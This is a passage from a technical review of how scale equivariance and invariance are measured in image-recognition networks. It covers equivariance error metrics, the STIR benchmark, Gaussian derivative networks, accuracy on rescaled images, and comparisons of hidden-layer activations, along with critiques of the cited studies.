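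For a network Φ, both papers by Sosnovik and colleagues measure the equivariance error as

$$\Delta = \frac{\|L_s\Phi(x) - \Phi(L_s x)\|^2}{\|L_s\Phi(x)\|^2},$$

where $L_s$ stands for rescaling, including the move along the stack when it acts on activations. Exact equivariance gives zero. If the two sets of activations have equal norms, Δ equals 2(1 − c), where c is their cosine similarity. A score of 0.06 then means a similarity of 0.97, and activations with no similarity score 2.

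In the 2019 paper, the error was not much above 0.06 even with 50 layers. Worrall and Welling report average errors below 0.01 for networks of one to three layers, but they do not square the norms as the 2019 paper does. On their measure, 0.06 would be about 0.24, so the published errors are comparable only after conversion. All these networks had random weights, and training could change the errors.

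The 2021 paper compared single layers on MNIST-scale, a set of handwritten digits rescaled to between 30% and 100% of their original size. Each error it reports is a sum of Δ over several scale factors.

| How the layer builds its filters | Equivariance error | Digits misclassified by the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out weights (factors of 2 only) | 0.0 | 1.97% |
| Fitted to the pixel grid (DISCO) | 0.004 | 1.52% |
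| Hermite functions | 0.107 | 1.68% |
| B-splines | 0.163 | 1.74% |
| Fourier functions | 0.170 | 1.88% |
| Radial functions | 0.200 | 1.74% |

An ordinary network misclassified 2.02%. Sosnovik and colleagues conclude that lower equivariance error leads to better classification, but the table supports this only loosely. Radial functions have the largest equivariance error but classify better than Fourier functions, and spread-out weights have no measured equivariance error but barely beat the ordinary network. Spread-out weights may do poorly because they cover only factors of 2. If so, nearly exact equivariance at many sizes matters more than exact equivariance at a few.

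The largest errors come from truncating the range of scales. A network can store only a finite stack of scales, and filters that combine scales need values from beyond its end. Worrall and Welling found that the error "blows up" once an activation's receptive field reaches the end of the stack. To limit this, they alternate filters that use two scales with filters that use only one. Sosnovik and colleagues also found that the error grew when filters combined more scales and when the image was shrunk by a factor of more than 16.

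Smaller errors come from the pixel grid and from cutting off the Gaussian functions, which in theory extend infinitely. Image borders add further errors because a large copy of a filter reaches past the edge sooner than a small one.

So in a network with known scaled circuitry, a sound test should find a small but non-zero error in the middle of the scale range and a larger one near the ends. A realistic score for a deep network is a few hundredths on the squared measure. A test that requires almost exact equality at every size will reject networks that have scaled copies by design.

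### The STIR benchmark

A small equivariance error doesn't guarantee that a network will recognise objects at sizes absent from its training data. *Just a Matter of Scale?* (Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Scaled and Translated Image Recognition benchmark (STIR) to test recognition at such sizes. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows an object at one of 48 sizes, from 17 to 64 pixels wide. The four separate tasks are to classify 36 emojis, ten handwritten digits, 16 kinds of traffic sign and nine kinds of object in aerial photographs. The emojis are drawn afresh from vector graphics at each size, so resampling artefacts cannot affect those results.

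In the All2All scenario, the networks are trained and tested on all object sizes. In the other three, they are trained on only the small (17–32 pixels), medium (33–48) or large (49–64) objects and tested on the remaining sizes.

Altstidl and colleagues compared nine small networks:

- an ordinary convolutional network
- a spatial transformer, which learns to warp the image before classifying it
- an ensemble that runs one network on the image at three resolutions and averages the features
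- two networks by Sosnovik and colleagues, one with Hermite functions and one with DISCO kernels
- two older designs that resize filters or images
- their own PixelPool and SlicePool, which enlarge a 7 × 7 template in steps of two pixels for as long as it fits the input

PixelPool takes the maximum over scale separately at each position. SlicePool finds the scale with the strongest response in a channel and keeps the whole grid for that scale.

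Accuracy was generally high when training covered all sizes. After training on medium objects only, PixelPool ranked in the top three networks on three of the four tasks. The ensemble, SlicePool and the two networks by Sosnovik and colleagues each ranked in the top three on two tasks, one of the older designs did so on one, and the ordinary network did so on none.

On the digits, most networks became less accurate as the size moved away from the training range, especially towards smaller sizes. The ensemble, PixelPool and SlicePool stayed the most accurate, followed by the Hermite and DISCO networks. The spatial transformer and the two older designs did about as well as the ordinary network. None of the nine kept its accuracy at sizes far from those in training.

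Altstidl and colleagues also measured equivariance directly. They cropped the activations to the region of the object, resized them to a common size and calculated

$$\epsilon = \frac{\|x_{s_1} - x_{s_2}\|^2}{\|x_{s_2}\|^2}$$

for the activations at two object sizes. They could do this for only four of the networks. Among these, those with smaller errors were generally more accurate. But when they trained the same design repeatedly from different random starting weights, the runs with smaller errors were not noticeably more accurate. The link between designs may therefore come from something else that differs between them, such as the number of sizes they cover. The measure also breaks down when the activations in the denominator are zero, which left some results on the other tasks undefined.

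With SlicePool, it is possible to see which copy of the template a channel uses. Altstidl and colleagues tested their best SlicePool network on a smiling emoji at all 48 sizes. In ten of the last layer's 32 channels, the size of the selected copy correlated with the size of the emoji at above 0.9. Every channel had copies at many sizes, so a test that looked for this correlation in single channels, using one image, would have missed most of the channels. With PixelPool, the selected copies were up to 57 pixels wide near the centre of the image and smaller towards the borders. Altstidl and colleagues suspect a border effect, because they had left out the usual padding to save computation.

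### Gaussian derivative networks and unseen sizes

More recent designs do better on unseen sizes. Lindeberg introduced Gaussian derivative networks in *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2020), and *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2024) developed them further. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, added residual sums, which made much deeper networks practical. Apart from constant factors, each filter has the form

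$$w(x; \sigma) = \sum_\alpha C_\alpha\, \sigma^{|\alpha|}\, \partial^\alpha g(x; \sigma),$$

where g is a Gaussian of width σ, |α| is the order of the derivative, and training sets the coefficients C. With first and second derivatives only, a filter has five coefficients. The factor $\sigma^{|\alpha|}$ keeps responses comparable across sizes. Enlarging an image by 2, for example, halves its slopes, but the matching filter has twice the σ, so the product is unchanged.

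The network runs six copies of an 18-layer network side by side. The copies share all their coefficients, and their values of σ are spaced by a factor of √2. The network then pools the six outputs, for instance by taking the maximum. Perzanowski and Lindeberg prove that this design gives exact scale invariance for continuous images if σ varies continuously over an unlimited range. If the copies are spaced by a factor of √2, the proof covers only scale factors that are powers of √2, and the range of σ must still be unlimited.

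The residual sums preserve equivariance because both terms belong to the same copy of the network. Longon hypothesizes that ResNet18's residual sums instead combine a small and a large version of a feature. The scale-equivariant networks are therefore a known case of scaled circuitry, but they don't use the mechanism Longon proposes.

Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained on images at one size and tested at nine sizes, from half to double the training size. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at the training size was 92.2–92.5%, depending on the pooling method, and it stayed fairly flat across the range with maximum pooling or a smooth version of it. On STL-10, accuracy at the training size was 88.2–89.5%. With the same two pooling methods, accuracy did not fall as the images grew to double size, but at half size it was up to 9–11.5 points lower. They attribute this drop mainly to the pixel grid and possibly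 to the mirrored margins they added around the smaller images.

As the test images grew, σ increased proportionally in the copies that contributed most to the classification. This is more direct evidence than accuracy that the shared weights were working as intended. Using the trained weights in a network with more closely spaced copies improved accuracy at unseen sizes only slightly, so the gaps between scales had reduced accuracy very little.

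Perzanowski and Lindeberg also trained a DISCO network with about five times as many weights as their own. On CIFAR-10 it was nearly 4 points more accurate at the training size but fell behind once the size differed by a factor of about √2. Its accuracy dropped sharply for larger images, even though DISCO layers have very small equivariance errors. A loss of accuracy at new sizes is therefore not evidence that scaled copies are missing. They suggest that the mirrored margins or the DISCO network's settings may have caused the drop, but leave further tuning to future work. Their own network also had the flattest accuracy curves on STIR's traffic signs and aerial images, although they did not match the networks' numbers of weights.

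Another recent paper, *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, adapts existing networks by adding a canonicaliser, a component that brings features to a standard form before further processing. The paper tests this method on images with individually resized objects, comparing it with ordinary training on rescaled images and with training that penalises the equivariance error directly. A network can have a low equivariance error without separate detectors for each size, since neither the canonicaliser nor the penalty requires them.

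## Accuracy tests on rescaled images

The simplest test of scale invariance is to resize the test images, run the network again and compare the outputs, without examining the network's internals. Researchers record up to three quantities. Accuracy is the share of images labelled correctly at each size. Agreement is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after resizing, whether or not it is correct. The third is the change in confidence, the probability the network assigns to the label it predicted at the original size.

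One of these measures can change much more than another. If a network labels 70 of 100 photographs correctly at each size, its accuracy is constant, but as many as 60 of its labels may have changed, because the correctly labelled photographs may differ between sizes. When two classes have almost equal probabilities, the label can change while the confidence barely does.

### Five ways to resize a dog

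Suppose a 224 × 224 photograph shows a dog in the middle of a lawn. The dog is 96 pixels wide and 4 metres from the camera, and there are trees 20 metres away. The table compares five ways to double or halve the dog's size in the image.

| Procedure | Dog's new width | Background | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop the central 112 × 112 pixels and enlarge them | 192 | Three quarters of the picture disappears and the rest doubles in size | Blur, because interpolation adds no detail |
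| Shrink the photograph and pad it | 48 | Halves in size | Padding fills three quarters of the frame and adds a sharp border; fine detail disappears |
| Enlarge the whole photograph to 448 × 448 | 192 | Doubles in size, with nothing lost | Blur; the network's last grid grows from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 |
| Cut out the dog, fill the hole and paste the dog back at half size | 48 | Unchanged | Traces of filling and pasting; the dog loses detail |
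| Move the camera 2 metres closer | 192 | Grass beside the dog doubles in size, but the trees grow by only 11% | New detail appears and the perspective changes |

None of the first four procedures reproduces a real change of distance. If the predicted label changes after cropping, the cause may be the missing lawn or the blur rather than the dog's size. Cropping can also help the classifier by removing a distracting object.

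Simple controls can separate some of these effects. Blanking out everything beyond the central 112 × 112 pixels, while leaving the dog 96 pixels wide, measures the effect of context. Shrinking the photograph and enlarging it back to full size measures the effect of lost detail. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) prove that interpolating an already reduced image adds no information about the objects in it, but that a crop from the full-resolution original can restore detail.

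### Enlarging an image by one pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shrank ImageNet photographs to 100 pixels on the shorter side, placed them on a black 224 × 224 background and then enlarged them by one pixel, a scale factor of about 1.01. In other versions of the test, they shifted the image by one pixel or replaced the black with a smooth continuation of the photograph. People cannot see these one-pixel changes, but in some of the tests they changed a network's label for nearly 30% of the 1,000 photographs.

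The small size of the embedded photographs accounts for much of this. A one-pixel change altered about 10% of the newer networks' labels when the photographs nearly filled the frame, compared with about 30% at 100 pixels. Training also affects the results. Two separately trained versions of ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, changed 20% and 29% of their labels after one-pixel shifts on a black background, but only 6% and 14% with crops like those used in training.

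Azulay and Weiss give two explanations. Stride breaks shift equivariance, and networks learn invariance only for images that resemble their training data. Photographers favour certain sizes and positions, so almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face. Sensitivity was close to zero for test photographs that had very similar photographs in the training set and approached 30% for the least typical ones. Networks that blur their activations before each stride still changed about 15% of their predicted labels when a small photograph embedded in a larger image moved by one pixel.

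A label that flips at s = 1.01 is weak evidence about whether the network has detectors for dogs of different sizes. Accuracy over a wide range of sizes could remain fairly steady even if individual labels flip back and forth.

### Objects are larger in training than in testing

Even the standard ImageNet test involves a change of size. The usual training procedure selects a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to 224 × 224. For testing, the usual procedure resizes the shorter side to 256 and takes the central 224 × 224 pixels. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out the consequence for a square photograph. If the training crop covers a fraction σ² of the area, its sides are σ times as long as the photograph's, so resizing enlarges its contents by an extra factor of 1/σ. The same object's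 sizes in testing and training then have the ratio

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{256}{224}.$$

Since σ ranges from 0.28 to 1, an object may appear in testing at about a third of its size in training. The average ratio is about 0.80.

This suggests that enlarging the test images by about 1.25 should improve accuracy. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on larger and smaller versions of the test images:

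| Test image width (pixels) | Scale factor s | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.29 | 29.4 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 65.4 |
| 224 | 1 | 77.0 |
| 256 | 1.14 | 78.0 |
| 288 | 1.29 | 78.4 |
| 320 | 1.43 | 78.3 |
| 384 | 1.71 | 77.7 |
| 448 | 2 | 76.6 |

Accuracy peaked at 288 pixels, or s = 1.29, and was almost the same at double size as at the original size. It fell sharply at 64 pixels, partly because the objects were small and partly because the last grid shrank from 7 × 7 to 2 × 2, so the network averaged each channel over 4 positions instead of 49. The share of averages equal to zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the final layer had not been trained on such inputs. Retraining only the last layers at 320 pixels raised accuracy from 78.3% to 79.8%, so part of the error at unfamiliar sizes arises after the convolutional detectors.

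### How much accuracy classifiers lose

Resizing only the object avoids losing context. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut animals out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes and used an image generator to blend the resized animals back in. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the animal covers 10%, 8% or 5% of the picture. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, 5% is the area of a square 50 pixels wide. To partly control for traces left by editing, Li and colleagues also ran the photographs through the generator with no edits specified.

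| Network | Original accuracy (%) | Control | 10% | 8% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 21.3 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 95.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 14.5 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 96.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 96.4 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

Transformers combine information from different parts of an image through learned, input-dependent weights instead of fixed filters. The newer networks lose much less accuracy than ResNet-50, but all of them are less accurate on small animals. Smaller changes in size reduce accuracy less. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* reports that a Swin transformer's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 74.7% when the object shrank to 0.7 times its original size, and to 78.5% when it grew to 1.3 times.

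Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, tested 20 ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet18, on progressively smaller images to find the smallest relative size at which each network kept a set fraction of its original accuracy. Networks with higher original accuracy had smaller minimum sizes (r = −0.89). The fitted line gives a minimum size of 0.74 for a network with 70% accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. Including the number of weights barely improves the prediction.

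Those minimum sizes are hard to compare with other results because Kirupakaran does not state the fraction retained or how the test shrinks and pads the images. Kirupakaran also misinterprets the deviations from the line. ResNet18's minimum size is 0.022 above the prediction, which means that the network tolerates less shrinking than predicted, but the paper describes this as greater tolerance.

Networks that are more accurate on ImageNet do not always tolerate size changes better. *PUG* (2023) used 3D graphics to render objects from 151 ImageNet classes at seven sizes, which avoids cropping, padding and pasting. Among 11 networks, it found no significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the rendered images. A large vision transformer scored 85.8% on ImageNet and 46.4% across the seven sizes. A version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored 72.8%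 and 50.6%. Training data varied widely among these networks but not among Kirupakaran's, which may explain why the results disagree. The low scores also reflect the artificial look of the images, so the gap from ImageNet does not measure sensitivity to size.

The label ResNet18 gives a photograph can depend on how the photograph is framed. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried 324 combinations of zoom and position on every image. ResNet18 classified 69.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly with the standard crop, and 95.2% correctly with at least one of the 324 combinations. So at least 25.7% of the photographs were mislabeled with the standard crop but labeled correctly with another framing. Choosing the best framing requires knowing the correct label, so 95.2% is not achievable in practice, and random guessing would score 32.4% with 324 attempts. Averaging ResNet18's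 predictions over a selection of the zoomed-in versions, which doesn't require knowing the label, gave 71.5% accuracy. Averaging over zoomed-out versions gave 56.8%.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still have difficulty with small objects. Shi and colleagues tested 12 of these models, up to GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. The models divide an image into patches, and the share of objects they found rose gradually with the number of patches across each object. The object size at which a model found half the objects varied between models, from less than 0.3 to 1.28 patches per side.

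### Where the tolerance comes from

Random training crops vary both the size and the position of objects. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) separated these effects by training ResNet18 with different crops and testing it on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Training crops | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Central, fixed size | 63.5 |
| Central, random size | 67.8 |
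| Random position, fixed size | 67.9 |
| Central, fixed size, after a random shift of up to 30% | 69.1 |
| Central, random size, after the same shift | 69.3 |
| Standard random size and position | 70.1 |

Varying the image size during training helps on its own but adds only 0.2 points once training includes large shifts. These figures measure ordinary accuracy, not tolerance to rescaling. To measure that tolerance, Bouchacourt and colleagues compared the activations just before the final layer for an image and its enlarged version. Their score is (b − d)/b, where d is the cosine distance between the two activations and b is the distance for two unrelated images. A score of 1 means enlarging the image has no effect.

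ResNet18 and a vision transformer had similar scores for scale, and the standard training crops barely raised them. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from variation already present in the photographs. For scale, their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because training did not change the average score and only made the scores less variable. An untrained network has not learned to recognise dogs at different sizes, so a high score may only reflect the similarity between an image and its enlargement.

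Tests of the predicted label give clearer evidence that training matters. In *PUG*, a ResNet50 trained on medium-sized rendered animals recognised small and large ones well, while one trained only on small animals did worse on the other sizes. Azulay and Weiss trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various resizing augmentations, which improved stability mainly within the range of changes used in training. The distribution of sizes matters too. When Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the range of crop areas but made very small crops much more common, accuracy fell to 63.7%, about the same as with fixed central crops. Very small crops make objects much larger than in testing, but they also often miss the object.

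Accuracy loss also varies with training within a single architecture. Li and colleagues tested several versions of ResNet-50 on animals covering 5% of the picture. A version trained with many standard image variations lost 17.5 points, compared with 21.3 for the ordinary version and 25.5 for one trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors). Architecture may still contribute, but convolution alone does not determine the loss, since ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50 are both convolutional and are at opposite ends of the earlier table.

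### What a stable label leaves open

Suppose three networks label the example photograph "dog" whether the dog is 48, 96 or 192 pixels wide. The first has scaled copies of its detectors for eyes, ears and muzzles. The second recognises fur, which looks similar enough at all three sizes. The third has learned two unrelated views, a four-legged outline for distant dogs and a face for close-ups. All three networks' output labels are invariant at the tested sizes, and their accuracy curves could be identical.

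Testing more sizes would not reliably separate them, because a dip between two sizes could come from either the gap between the outline and the face or a pair of scaled ring detectors. Changing the training data does not settle the question either. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape. It lost 24.2 points on the smallest animals, 3 more than the ordinary version. This is compatible with texture helping networks cope with changes of size, but the altered training images also differ from photographs in other ways.

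Kirupakaran also measured how stable each network's internal features were as images shrank, and found no correlation with the stability of its accuracy (r = −0.003). With only 20 networks, the 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.48, so there could still be a moderate correlation in either direction. Longon removed particular channels and then repeated the accuracy test. This method can show which channels the predicted label depends on at each image size, but not whether their detectors are scaled copies of one another.

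## Comparing hidden layers before and after rescaling

To find out how a network keeps its label stable when an image is rescaled, researchers run it on the original and rescaled images, then compare the activations of one layer. In an invariant layer, each channel responds as before. In a layer with scaled copies of its filters, the activity moves to other channels, so a channel-by-channel comparison shows a large change even if that change is perfectly predictable.

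Every measure of this kind therefore involves an assumption about $M_g$, the map from the activations before rescaling to those after. Some measures take $M_g$ to be the identity, some use another map chosen in advance, and some fit a map to data. Others test only whether a suitable map could exist.

### Firing rates of single units

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, score one unit at a time. A unit fires when its activation exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each unit so that it fires on 1% of random inputs. They then take the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, transform each one by various amounts and count how often the unit still fires. The score is

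$$S = \frac{L}{G},$$

where L is the share of transformed inputs on which the unit fires and G is the share of random inputs on which it fires. With G = 0.01, a unit that fires on every transformed input scores 100. A unit that always fires has L = G = 1, so it scores only 1. Goodfellow and colleagues tested shifts and rotations, using synthetic gratings and video, but not changes of size.

Kanazawa, Sharma and Jacobs (2014), in *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the score to measure scale invariance. They trained two small networks on handwritten digits of varying size. One was an ordinary network, and the other ran each filter on several resized copies of its input and kept the largest response at each position. They took the images that most activated each unit, rescaled them by ten factors from 0.3 to 1.2, and averaged the scores of the highest-scoring 20% of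 units in each layer. The network that used resized copies scored higher and misclassified fewer digits (3.1% compared with 3.5%).

This score can be the same for two detectors that respond to rings of different sizes, as with the ring detectors from the first section. Suppose the firing threshold is 0.5. When detector A's preferred ring (radius 4) is rescaled, A fires at six of the ten scale factors (0.7 to 1.2) and scores 60. Detector B also scores 60 when its preferred ring (radius 8) is rescaled. The scores don't reflect that A responds to the smaller rings that B misses.

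A unit that takes the larger of A and B responds equally to both preferred rings, but its score depends on the starting image. Starting from radius 8, it fires at nine of the ten factors and scores 90. Starting from radius 4, it scores 60, because most factors in the range from 0.3 to 1.2 shrink the ring and there is no detector for smaller rings.

In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) tested whether the firing-rate score rises with invariance. They trained small networks on increasingly varied rotations, shifts or changes of size, which should make the activations more invariant. The score did not rise accordingly, and in many cases it fell. However, they had estimated the 1% threshold from a normal distribution to save memory, so they were not testing exactly the original score.

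Their alternative is the normalised variance,

$$NV = \frac{\text{variance across versions of one image, averaged over images}}{\text{variance across images, averaged over transformations}}.$$

An invariant unit scores 0. A score above 1 means that transforming an image changes the activation more than switching to a different image does. The measure detected the extra invariance, mostly in the fully connected layers near the output. The result for scale is hard to interpret because two thirds of the transformations in the scaling test stretched the image in only one direction.

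### Maps fitted to data

Lenc and Vedaldi learn $M_g$ from examples. An unrestricted linear map between two sets of d activations has d² weights, far too many to learn reliably. Even for a small array of hand-designed image features, a map fitted by ordinary least squares to 1,000 images failed badly on new ones. They therefore restrict the map so that each predicted activation depends only on activations near the corresponding position.

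For convolutional networks, they insert a transformation layer that works in two steps:

1. It moves every activation to the grid position where the rescaling would carry it, rounded to the nearest cell.
2. It applies a bank of small trainable filters, one for each channel, which can mix channels and interpolate between neighbouring positions.

If every channel is invariant, the best filters leave them unchanged. If channel B is an enlarged copy of channel A in the same layer, the filter that predicts B after the image is enlarged should use A.

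Lenc and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. They rescaled an image by a factor of √2, ran the network up to the chosen layer, applied the transformation layer to undo the rescaling, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. For this test, they trained the transformation layer to restore correct labels. Without rescaling, AlexNet's top guess was wrong 43% of the time.

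| Position of the transformation layer | Error on rescaled images | Channels counted as invariant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | – |
| After Conv1 | 45% | 95 of 96 |
| After Conv2 | 48% | 69 of 256 |
| After Conv3 | 49% | 295 of 384 |
| After Conv4 | 49% | 378 of 384 |
| After Conv5 | 50% | 252 of 256 |

In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments on changes of scale, a learned map reduced the error by 11 to 16 percentage points compared with leaving the features unchanged. This contradicts their statement that the map is no better because the network has already learned to be invariant. The statement does fit left-right mirroring, where the error was only 44% without any map.

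To count invariant channels, they replaced the learned filters with filters that copy a channel to itself. They started with the channels that depended most on themselves and stopped when classification performance dropped by 5%. By this count, nearly all channels in Conv4 and Conv5 are invariant, but the criterion is lenient. Ring detector A still gives 67% of its full response when the ring changes by a factor of √2, so copying A to itself might be accurate enough to preserve the label. A factor of 2 would be a much stricter test, because the response drops to 20%. The high count for Conv1 is less surprising, because first-layer filters mostly detect edges, which look similar at both sizes.

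Another problem with training on labels is that a map can help the classifier without recovering the original activations. For upside-down images, Lenc and Vedaldi compared label training with training a map to reproduce the activations. From Conv3 onwards, label training gave a lower classification error but a worse match to the activations. Part of the improvement on rescaled images may therefore come from adapting the features to unfamiliar inputs, as when Touvron and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a network. The results show that much of the information needed for the label survives rescaling in a form that linear filters can use, but not that the rest of the layer's activity is predictable.

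### Maps fixed in advance

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, choose the map beforehand and measure how fast the network departs from it. Let $g_t$ enlarge an image by a factor of $e^t$. The Lie derivative is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\, M_{g_t}^{-1} f(g_t \cdot x)\,\Big|_{t=0}.$$

The test rescales the image by a tiny amount, runs the network, undoes the rescaling on the output and measures how fast the result changes. If the network is equivariant with the chosen output map $M_g$, the result stays constant and its derivative is zero. The local equivariance error is the squared length of this derivative, averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs. For class probabilities, $M_g$ is the identity. For a stack of feature grids, $M_g$ resizes every grid and keeps the channels separate.

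A derivative describes only tiny changes. Detector A's response peaks at its preferred ring, so the derivative there is zero, even though the response falls to 0.2 when the ring doubles in size. At a radius of 5.7 pixels, the response falls at a rate of 1.08 per doubling. If the derivative were zero for every possible image, the network would also be equivariant to large changes, but a small average error does not guarantee this. Gruver and colleagues describe the measure as a proxy for equivariance to large transformations.

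The main advantage of the Lie derivative is that it splits the error between layers. If layer h comes before layer f, then

$$\mathcal{L}(f \circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + df\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

where df is the matrix of derivatives of f. The total is the error that f adds plus the error from h, which f may amplify or reduce. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for scaling as for shifts and rotations. Gruver and colleagues conclude that the main cause is aliasing, in which a grid records a pattern too fine for it as a false, coarser pattern. On eight evenly spaced samples, for example, a wave with five cycles looks identical to one with three. If the image shifts to the right, the false wave moves to the left. Downsampling causes aliasing, and so do ReLUs and similar functions, because they create new fine detail.

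This breakdown therefore mainly locates a general problem with pixel grids and shows little about how a layer represents size. It would also count scaled copies as errors, because activity moves from channel A to channel B when a ring grows, but the preset map keeps every channel separate. If a later unit takes the larger of the two activations, much of the error cancels, but the breakdown would still assign errors to both layers.

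Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, show that a preset map can be misleading. They built a network for sets of points that is exactly equivariant to rotation and compared it with ordinary networks using a normalised Lie derivative error. This network had an error of 1.00, while an ordinary network trained on rotated data had an error of 0.37. An untrained network had the lowest error, 0.25, because its output barely depended on its input.

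Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, allow activity to move between channels. For each channel c, they look for the channel c′ whose transformed grid best matches what c outputs for the transformed image:

$$\text{Equivariance}(c, g) = \max_{c'}\, \text{corr}\big(f(g \cdot x)_c,\; g \cdot f(x)_{c'}\big).$$

If the best match is c itself, the channel is invariant apart from the change of position. Bruintjes and colleagues use correlation because cosine similarity rises with the average activation, whether or not the patterns match. For example, the two-cell patterns (10, 11) and (11, 10) are opposite and have a correlation of −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.995.

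One study tested shifts and quarter turns on six ImageNet networks, including a later version of InceptionV1. In the early layers of all six, rotation equivariance was higher than rotation invariance, which suggests that some channels are rotated copies of others. Part of this gap is built into the measures, because a channel's best match among all channels can't be worse than its match with itself. Chance also raises the best-match score. In ResNet18's last layer, which has 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, the best match for a single image would have a correlation of about 0.4 even if the activations were random and unrelated. A sound test would subtract the score for mismatched images.

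Bruintjes and colleagues note that their method requires a transformation that maps the grid onto itself, which rules out scaling by non-integer factors. The method also searches within one layer, while scaled copies are usually in different layers. The search could be extended to earlier layers. For s = 2, this would not require resizing the activations if the later layer's grid is half as fine.

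### Measures that leave the map open

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, do not specify $M_g$, but they do restrict its form. They arrange a layer's activations in a matrix with one row per grid position and one column for every channel of every image. A second matrix contains the activations for the transformed images. After reducing each matrix to the directions that explain 99% of its variance, they apply canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of rows in each matrix such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation of pair i, with weights $w_i$ and $v_i$, the two scores are

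$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^r \rho_i, \qquad S_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^r \rho_i\, \frac{|\langle w_i, v_i\rangle|}{\|w_i\|\,\|v_i\|}.$$

The first score is high if a linear map between positions can predict the new activations from the old ones. The second is high only if the same combinations of positions also work before and after. The second formula needs care because it compares w with v, which makes sense only in shared coordinates, and the two matrices are reduced separately.

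In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, $S_{\text{equiv}}$ was about 0.95 in the early layers and declined with depth, while $S_{\text{inv}}$ rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both measures settled within the first ten passes through the training data. In a separate comparison, training on transformed images raised $S_{\text{equiv}}$ in the deepest layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, and $S_{\text{inv}}$ from 0.28 to 0.41.

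These scores mix the effect of size with those of rotation and position, because Lin and colleagues combined a rotation of up to 15 degrees, a shift of up to 5% of the image and a rescaling by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The largest rescaling moves a point at the middle of one edge by 5% of the image's width, while the largest rotation moves it by 13%, so the scores may reflect rotation more than size. Lin and colleagues also tested scaling alone, by factors from 0.8 to 1.2, and $S_{\text{equiv}}$ stayed above 0.85. However, they rescaled the activations instead of the images, so this test checked the formula rather than the network.

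SEIS also cannot detect when information moves from one channel to another, because it treats each channel as a separate observation and looks for one map between positions that works for all of them. Schlesinger and colleagues confirmed this with networks in which rotating the image mixes the channels in a known way. SEIS classified the information as destroyed, although the network had only moved it to other channels. The decline of $S_{\text{equiv}}$ with depth in ResNet-18 could therefore mean that information disappears or moves between channels, as it would with scaled copies.

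#### Mutual information

Schlesinger and colleagues propose two tests that don't require knowing how the channels mix. Let Y be a layer's output for a random image and Y′ its output for the transformed image. Their first test uses normalised mutual information,

$$\text{NMI}(Y, Y') = \frac{2\, I(Y; Y')}{H(Y) + H(Y')},$$

where H is the information in one output, in bits, and I is the information the two outputs share. NMI equals 1 exactly when each output determines the other. If a layer is equivariant to an invertible transformation, $M_g$ turns Y into Y′ and its inverse turns Y′ back into Y, so NMI must be 1. A lower value rules out equivariance.

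The test covered all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels, with the filter outputs reduced to coarse sums. The Laplacian filter, which treats all directions alike, had an NMI of 1 for every quarter turn. The Sobel-X filter, which measures brightness changes from left to right, had an NMI of 0.195 for a turn of 90 degrees but 1 for a half turn. A half turn reverses the sign of its output, and the test detected this as equivariance even though the sign change was not specified in advance.

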